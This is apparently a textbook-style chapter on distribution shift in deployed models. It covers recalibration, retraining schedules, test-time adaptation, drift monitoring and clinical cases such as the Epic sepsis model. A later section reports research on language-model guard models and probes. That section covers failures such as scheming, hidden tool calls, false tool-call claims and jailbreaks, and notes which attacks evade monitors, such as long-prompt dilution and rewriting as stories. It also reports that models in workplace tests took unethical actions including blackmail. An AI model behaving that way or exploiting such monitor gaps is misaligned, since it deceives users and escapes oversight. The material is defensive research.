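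Changing the intercept is the right correction for label shift. In the earlier X-ray example, an outbreak raised the prevalence at hospital B from 2% to 20%, but the network still gave 17% for an image whose correct probability was now 71%. The odds of disease before seeing any image had risen by a factor of 12.25, so setting a to ln 12.25, or about 2.5, corrects every prediction. A hospital that only needs yes-or-no answers can get the same decisions by lowering its threshold from 50% to 7.5% instead.

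Recalibration can't help when the model ranks patients in the wrong order. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction from blood samples and other fluids, therefore matches the size of the update to the kind of failure. If the model still ranks patients correctly, changing the intercept, or the intercept and slope, may be enough. If the links between the inputs and the outcome have changed substantially, the developer may have to re-estimate some or all of the model's weights, which takes more data.

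### Recalibration against refitting in clinical models

Schnellinger and colleagues compared these options over 24 quarters. The table shows results for updating every quarter, first using only the newest quarter's patients and then adding patients from the previous seven quarters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The calibration slope is the b that would best correct the predictions, so its ideal value is 1.

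| Update | Brier score, newest quarter | AUC | Slope | Brier score, eight quarters | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.803 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.917 |
| Refit all weights | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

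With one quarter of data, refitting was no better than doing nothing by the Brier score and much worse by the slope. Refitting had to estimate 15 numbers from the quarter's roughly 60 deaths, while recalibration estimated one or two. Adding older patients brought refitting close to recalibration but never past it.

Recalibration improved the model only slightly. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored about 0.115, and recalibration took a weak model from slightly worse than that to slightly better. The simulation also updated the model sooner than a real hospital could. It used each quarter's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, but a hospital would have to wait a year for those outcomes.

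Updating a model can make it worse when nothing has changed. When the event rate stayed constant in the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone, because each update added some sampling error. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, the model without updates drifted further out of calibration at each step, though it ranked patients about as well as the updated models.

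This is an argument for updating a model only when there is evidence of a problem. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a test of that approach by Davis and colleagues, who monitored a model over six years. The model predicted kidney injury after a heart procedure, and their system retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. They reported that the monitored version was better calibrated than the original model and one retrained every year. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar rule, which is to recalibrate after moderate drift and retrain after severe drift, but only if the model's reliability has also fallen.

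### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Retraining on recent labelled data can handle any kind of shift, including concept shift, if there are enough new labels. The developer has to choose how far back the data should go. A short window lets the model adapt quickly but contains few cases, while a long one mixes in cases from before the change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, chose a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

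The other choice is when to retrain. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The first retrained at regular intervals. The second retrained when the error over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. The third retrained when a detector called ADWIN detected a difference in error between the older and newer parts of a window of recent cases. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took some time to train and release. In the main experiment, the correct labelling rule changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 artificial cases. The table gives accuracy after the change.

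| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Rule alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly did best on sudden and gradual changes. It did worst of the three retraining policies when the rule alternated every 1,000 cases, although the 4-point gap between it and the error threshold could be due to chance. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two streams built from real data, one about network intrusions (84.4%, against 75.8% for the error threshold and 71.2% for ADWIN) and one about loan defaults (70.4%, against 66.7% and 69.2%). Dasari tested only three versions of each of these two streams.

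Much of the schedule's advantage came from setting the alarm threshold too low. The model's ordinary error was 23.8%, and the standard error with 200 cases is about 3 percentage points. The 27% threshold was therefore only about one standard error above normal, which made false alarms inevitable. When retraining was fast, the alarm-based policy used up its whole retraining allowance before the change. When retraining was slow, further false alarms were blocked while each retraining was under way. Accuracy after a sudden change was then 71.7%, compared with 49.3% when retraining was fast, and was about as good as the schedule's.

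ADWIN, by contrast, gave few false alarms but seldom detected gradual change, where it used only 30% of its allowance. The schedule can skip retrainings if training and releasing a model takes longer than the scheduled interval, which is easy to check for. For example, if the process takes 520 steps and retraining is scheduled every 500, every other retraining is skipped.

The choice of retraining policy barely affected accuracy when the model also learned a little from every labelled case as it arrived. On the artificial stream, accuracy was then between 77.1% and 77.4% under every policy, including no full retraining. But Dasari used a simple linear model and gave it each label immediately. A bank could not supply labels that quickly, because it has to wait to see which loans default.

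Other results are more favorable to alarms. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks. Running a detector on the model's outputs over a moving 14-day window, and updating the model when the detector raised an alarm, significantly improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a policy that learned from experience when retraining is worthwhile beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even though labels arrived late.

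*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that retraining after every detected shift works well when retraining is cheap but is far too frequent when it is expensive. A regular schedule is the safer default for an operator without a well-tested alarm. Dasari suggests a minimum schedule with extra retraining after alarms, but has not tested this.

### When predictions change the outcomes

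Retraining assumes that recent records show what would happen to new patients. This is no longer true once doctors act on a model's predictions, as they did with TREWS. Suppose 40% of intensive-care patients with a certain pattern of test results would die under ordinary care. A model flags them, doctors treat them early, and only 20% die. A model retrained on these records assigns the pattern a 20% risk of death. If the hospital flags only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, the new model won't flag these patients, and without early treatment 40% may die again.

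In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, they measured its *specificity*, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.

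After a single retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39%, so the hospital would have to flag many more survivors to catch the same share of deaths. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% in specificity if the hospital was already using one for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

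These results come from simulations, and the size of the effect depends on how doctors respond to the model, which hospitals rarely know in advance. If doctors ignored the model, the records would not change. Vaid and colleagues concluded that no updating method works everywhere. Their main recommendation, described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, is to record which patients' care a prediction has influenced, so that the developer can at least see how much of the new training data the model has altered.

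### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it is in use, without any labels. Tent is the method on which many later ones build. It tries to reduce the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33 and a 99–1 split has 0.06.

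Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. These rescale each internal feature x by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then apply a learned scale γ and shift β, giving γ(x − μ)/σ + β. For each batch of inputs, Tent works as follows:

1. It replaces the μ and σ from training with values computed from the batch.
2. The network makes its predictions.
3. Tent adjusts γ and β slightly, in the direction that lowers the average entropy. These numbers make up less than 1% of the network, and the change takes effect from the next batch.

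This method suits covariate shifts that affect every image in a similar way. Fog, for example, reduces contrast, which changes the average and spread of the network's activations, and the first step undoes part of that change. The method can't detect a change in the correct labels.

On the most heavily corrupted images in a standard ten-class test, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Its first step, recomputing μ and σ, cut the error to 17.3% on its own, so that step accounted for most of the improvement. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing alone and 50.2% for the best earlier robust training method.

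Lowering entropy makes a model more confident in the answers it already favours, which helps only if enough of them are right. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, its error fell from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they adapted a network from handwritten digits to house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Adaptation can also hurt when there is little to correct. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average and by 24.9 at the highest severity. But each of the three methods they tested did worse than the unchanged model in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the model already handled well.

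Sampling error can make correcting a small shift worse than ignoring it. Suppose a feature's average has moved by δ and its standard deviation is σ. Leaving the feature uncorrected gives a squared error of δ². Recentring it on the average of n new inputs gives an expected squared error of σ²/n, so recentring is better only if the shift is larger than σ/√n. With 64 inputs, this threshold is an eighth of a standard deviation. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that the break-even point also shrinks at a rate of 1/√n in a simple model of adaptation. They also show that two deployments can look identical in the unlabelled evidence an operator collects but need different responses, so no rule based on that evidence could choose the right method for both.

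### Collapse over long streams

Tent's early tests were short. Over a long period, a model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes until it gives the same few answers to every input. Researchers call this *collapse*. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the original, unadapted model.

They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the previous standard test. Each image had two kinds of corruption. Over the stream, one faded out as the other grew stronger, while overall difficulty stayed constant. As a remedy, they restored the original model every 1,000 batches of 64 images and let it adapt again. They applied this to ETA, a version of Tent that learns only from confident predictions that differ from earlier ones. The table shows average accuracy.

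| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputing μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ETA with regular resets (RDumb) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent ended up far less accurate than the model it started from. All but one of the existing adaptation methods that kept learning eventually collapsed, and the exception, EATA, collapsed with a different type of network. Recomputing μ and σ never collapsed, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Regular resets, which amount to falling back to an older model on a schedule, gave the best results.

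Short tests still miss collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none in a stream of 256 batches, but that stream is too short for RDumb to reach its first reset.

Resets discard what the model has usefully learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and the reset interval has to suit the data. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and they reset only the layers nearest the output. Adding this method to ROID, a strong 2024 method, gave 22.2% accuracy on the hard stream, compared with 15.4% for regular resets and 12.5% for ROID alone. When the corruptions lasted for unpredictable lengths of time, the new method reached 21.6%, while regular resets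 did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%).

Collapse remains a problem for test-time adaptation. REM, a 2025 method, raised one modern network's accuracy from 54.9% to 66.2% on the easy stream but lowered it from 14.8% to 11.0% on the hard stream. The best result on the hard stream was only 28.1%. An operator who uses test-time adaptation should keep the original model running alongside the adapted one and compare the two on some labelled cases.

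### Adaptive monitoring and the moving reference

A monitor can go out of date just as a model can. If a hospital never updates its monitor, the monitor will eventually flag every patient as different from the patients of ten years ago. *Adaptive monitoring* means revising the reference data, thresholds, labelling effort or model as deployment data arrive. The hospital might compare this winter's patients with last winter's instead of the summer's, or raise its alarm threshold after a run of false alarms. It might also label 20 cases a week in normal times and 100 after an alarm, or recalibrate the model and then monitor the new version.

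But if the reference moves with the data, the monitor can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and loses 0.5 points a week. The monitor compares each week's accuracy with the previous week's and raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than 2 points. Every comparison shows a loss of 0.5 points, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even though accuracy is down to 80% after 20 weeks. ADWIN failed to detect gradual change in Dasari's experiments for a similar reason, since it compares recent errors with slightly older ones.

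Retraining can hide a decline in the same way. If a hospital accepts any new version that scores within 2 points of the previous one, ten updates that each lose 1 point add up to the same 10-point loss.

The simplest remedy is for the monitor to compare every week with a fixed reference, the accuracy at launch. The loss then passes 2 points in week 5. A fixed reference will also raise alarms over harmless seasonal changes, so an operator may want both a moving reference to catch sudden failures and a fixed one to limit the total loss. When the fixed reference has to change, for instance because the hospital has replaced its scanners, someone should approve the change and record how the model performed against the old reference.

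Periodic audits are the other remedy. Every three months, the operator labels a random sample of cases and compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy at launch. In the example, accuracy has fallen by 6.5 points after 13 weeks. With 600 labelled cases from launch and 600 from the audit, a single test at the 5% level would detect that loss more than 95% of the time. The audit sample has to be random, even if most other labelling goes to cases the monitor flags as suspicious.

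## Experiments on monitors for language models

Most replies from a language model have no correct label to check against, so an operator cannot simply count errors. Many developers instead use a *guard model*, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations. The operator can then block a flagged reply or have a person read the conversation. Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so distribution shift can make it fail too.

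### Why guard models meet unfamiliar conversations

People's requests to language models vary with time and place. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied a collection of a million real prompts. They used MAUVE, a similarity score that falls toward 0 as two collections of text differ more. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different regions. They also compared small language models fine-tuned on prompts unlike those in the test with models fine-tuned on prompts similar to the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

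Guard models can do much worse on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on prompts from published collections and on 145 new prompts. The model with the best overall accuracy scored 91.0% on the published prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest gap among the ten models was 6.5 percentage points.

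Young suspects that some guard models had trained on the published prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research, so they may also have been harder. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a guard model trained on, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

### A benchmark with deliberate gaps

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on data with known gaps. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

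The training set has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write replies with different levels of harmful intent, and used another model to score how harmful each reply was. They left out seven kinds of failure and used them only for testing. Four involve unfamiliar prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
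- false claims about tool calls, such as telling the user that a failed action succeeded
- hidden tool calls, where the model takes an action that the user did not ask for and does not mention it
- insecure code

The other three involve ordinary prompts with unfamiliar replies:

- scheming, where the model plans to cause harm and avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy, or excessive flattery
- controlling replies, which push users towards actions that harm them

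To check whether the held-out failures had leaked into the guard models' training data, Feng and colleagues gave another language model a description of each kind of failure and had it look for matches in samples of the training and test data. It found matches in 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations. In the training data, the match rate was 7.8% for controlling replies, 2.9% for jailbreaks and at most 1.4% for the others. The researchers attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the checking model. However, the guard models caught controlling replies more often than any other held-out failure, so these replies may not have been entirely new to them.

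Some of these failures probably appeared in the pretraining text of the language models on which the guard models were built. Feng and colleagues argue that the test is still realistic because guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in training. At that threshold, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. It caught 82.7% of the controlling replies but less than 3% of the insecure code and of each kind of tool-call failure.

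### Training on more kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues then tested whether more diverse training data would close these gaps. For each kind of failure, they trained a guard model on the original data plus examples of the other six kinds.

An improvement might only mean that one of the six kinds closely resembled the test failure, as the two kinds of tool-call failure resemble each other. To check this, they also trained six separate guard models, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If diversity helps beyond such resemblances, the single model should catch more than the six separate models together. The table gives recall for the models based on Gemma 2 9B, none of which had trained on the kind of failure in the test.

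| Failure in the test | Original guard model | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

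The single model beat the original guard model on every kind of failure, but it clearly beat the six separate models only on scheming and hidden tool calls. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five other base models, recall on scheming rose every time, from 14–42% to 69–82%. Other results were less consistent. With the largest Gemma model, recall stayed flat for jailbreaks and fell from 84.7% to 81.5% for controlling replies. Insecure code remained almost undetectable, with a best result of about 10%.

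Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diversity alone, but their comparison may understate diversity's value. Each of the six separate models had its own 1% false alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single model flagged only 1%.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, offers a possible reason for the uneven results. The study used *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. A probe trained to recognise high-stakes situations from one kind of artificial conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on other kinds, but a probe trained to recognise whether a reply followed the user's instructions had an AUC of only 0.80. On real conversations, their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.59, respectively.

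High-stakes situations seem to have more in common with each other than the ways of failing to follow an instruction do. A developer therefore needs many kinds of example for instruction-following but may need only one or two for high-stakes situations. Checkervarty suggests measuring this in advance by training a probe on each kind of example and testing it on the others. This requires no deployment data, but the developer still has to think of the kinds of example to include.

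### Adding OOD detectors to guard models

An OOD detector can flag a conversation for being unfamiliar even if nobody anticipated the failure in it. Feng and colleagues tested one based on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations, so unfamiliar conversations should have a higher perplexity.

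Averaging over a whole conversation can hide a short anomaly. Suppose a model gives 195 of a conversation's 200 tokens a probability of one half and the other five a probability of one in a thousand. Those five tokens raise the perplexity only from 2 to about 2.3. This helps explain why perplexity detected sycophancy, where flattery fills the reply, better than false claims about tool calls, where only a few words are unusual.

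A second detector used the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal features and those of the safe training conversations. The researchers added each detector's score to the guard model's:

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the held-out failures. They combined the two detectors by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them. The table gives recall with Gemma 2 9B.

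| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
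| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages also include familiar unsafe conversations, on which recall was about 91% with or without the detectors. On the seven held-out failures alone, using both detectors raised average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of that gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. The detectors barely helped with the failures the guard model missed almost completely.

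Adding detectors could help more than using a much larger guard model. Among the Qwen2.5 models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for one about 20 times the size without them. The Gemma models did not show this advantage. The smallest one with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the largest one without them averaged 40.4%.

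Training on more kinds of failure helped more than the detectors did, though the detectors needed no new unsafe examples. For Gemma 2 9B, the added training raised average recall on the seven failures to 51.8%, and it also beat the detectors on average for each of the other five base models. Some of that advantage came from similarities between the added failures and the tested ones, and a developer facing a truly new failure might not have similar examples to train on.

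Combining several guard models did not work as well as using an OOD detector. The researchers trained five and used their highest score, but the published average was only 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model. The five gave very similar scores, so they tended to miss the same conversations.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

OOD detectors also flag harmless but unfamiliar conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. The guard model on its own flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

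After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data, its false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. A developer can therefore correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples once someone has noticed it and checked that the conversations are harmless.

However, the benchmark has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the guard model's perfect score could mean that it understood the conversations or that it rarely flags anything in Swahili. It is also unclear whether the 20 added examples would make the detector more likely to accept unsafe Swahili conversations.

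### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company's language model has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are unsafe. At the 1% false alarm rate that Feng and colleagues used, its monitor flags about 10,000 safe conversations. With a recall of 45.7%, it also flags about 46 of the 100 unsafe ones, so roughly one alarm in 220 is real. At a minute each, checking all the alarms takes about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 20 people.

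The guard model alone would catch about 39 unsafe conversations a day for the same number of false alarms, seven fewer than the two detectors. The detectors catch those extra seven only if the safe conversations resemble the training data. If 1% of the company's conversations were harmless but in an unfamiliar language, a detector that flagged 98% of them would add nearly 10,000 false alarms.

A stricter threshold saves work but removes much of the detectors' benefit. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, average recall was 35.5% with both detectors and 33.7% without them. Each day, the company would have about 5,000 false alarms, and the detectors would catch only about two more unsafe conversations.

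To cut false alarms to 100 a day, the company would need a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The benchmark has only 2,160 familiar safe conversations for testing, and 0.01% of 2,160 is less than one. A developer who wants a rate that low therefore needs a much larger sample of ordinary traffic to set the threshold.

### Longer inputs and Google's probes for Gemini

Reading every conversation with a second language model can take a lot of computation. Activation probes need far less because they use numbers the main model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

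The most damaging shift was in prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. An *attention probe*, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens, missed 10.0% of short attacks but 87.9% of long ones. As with perplexity, averaging diluted the signal from the few relevant tokens.

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks this design missed to 1.3%. But it made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory.

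A better design achieved much of the same improvement without training on long prompts. It averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere does not dilute the score of a suspicious passage. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Using the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt gives more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One probe that used the highest single-token score missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

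Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their comparison of training with and without long prompts is good evidence that training on a known shift helps with that shift, but other shifts remained difficult. The probe with the better design missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns, although its training data included some such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor.

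The researchers also combined the two kinds of monitor in a *cascade*. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

A cascade could also reduce the number of alarms that people have to check. Suppose a larger model reviews the company's 10,000 false alarms and 46 real ones, dismissing 95% of the false alarms and confirming 90% of the real ones. People would then have to check about 500 false alarms and 41 real ones. But if the first monitor flagged a conversation only because it was unfamiliar, the larger model may not recognise the failure either.

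### When an update makes a monitor out of date

A probe can face distribution shift even when users' requests stay the same, because updating the language model changes the activations the probe takes as input. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small language models and tested the probes after various updates to the models. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, while common forms of fine-tuning did so in between 43% and 54% of cases.

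The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different form. Realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, without new labels. An operator should therefore retest probes after every fine-tuning, even if the guard model and the users have not changed. Duan found that probes for personal information were the most fragile, so it makes sense to retest those first.

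### Training that carries over to new situations

Developers also train the language model itself to avoid unsafe behaviour, and this training has to work in new situations too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. In their main tests, the model acts on its own in a fictional workplace and can pursue its goal by doing something clearly unethical.

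Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in situations much like the tests cut the rate of unethical actions only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind reduced it to about 1%. But training so close to the tests did not reduce bad behaviour in separate, broader audits, so a developer who looked only at the original tests could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

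Training worked better with a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The researchers matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, and the rate of unethical actions was 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's published principles for its behaviour.

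Documents about those principles, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although they were not written for that test. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the workplace tests improved somewhat faster. This is the most direct evidence in the study for variety itself, and the effect was small. Teaching reasons that apply in many situations produced larger gains.

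What a model learns from safety training also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same safety fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. The fine-tuning examples fit more than one general rule, much as the old X-rays fit either meaning of the bright ring.

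Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations, so even a score of zero does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Monitoring is therefore still needed, but successful training makes each alarm less likely to be real. If better training cut the company's unsafe conversations from 100 a day to 10, a monitor with the same recall would catch four or five of them and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

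## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who run them

Hospitals and companies have published accounts of what happened to deployed models when conditions changed. Some of the changes were large, and in several cases a monitor or a staff member detected the change in time for someone to act. But nobody chose when these changes would happen or kept a comparison group, so we can rarely tell from the accounts what caused a change in performance or how much monitoring helped.

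### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019.

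Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the study's alert threshold, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the roughly 840 cases the model caught.

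Distribution shift may explain part of the gap between the two AUCs, but the two teams also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. The study is therefore stronger evidence for testing purchased models against a hospital's own definition of the disease than for any estimate of how much distribution shift reduced accuracy.

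Differences between hospitals are more direct evidence of a shift. A study of nine hospitals in one network, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests of the model.

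### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic sepsis model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. They lined up the 24 hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
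|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only some of the increase in the share of patients with an alert. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new kinds of patient or from patients becoming sicker.

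Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the study can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many may have been for patients in danger, since more than a quarter of people hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have prompted an unsuitable response to COVID-19.

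The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. Counting the patients with alerts could have revealed the problem sooner. The average share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for nine weeks, then reached 15% in the third week after the first case. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off that week without needing any diagnoses. But Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average, and staff could not have decided from the count alone whether to switch the model off.

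### A new version tuned to each hospital

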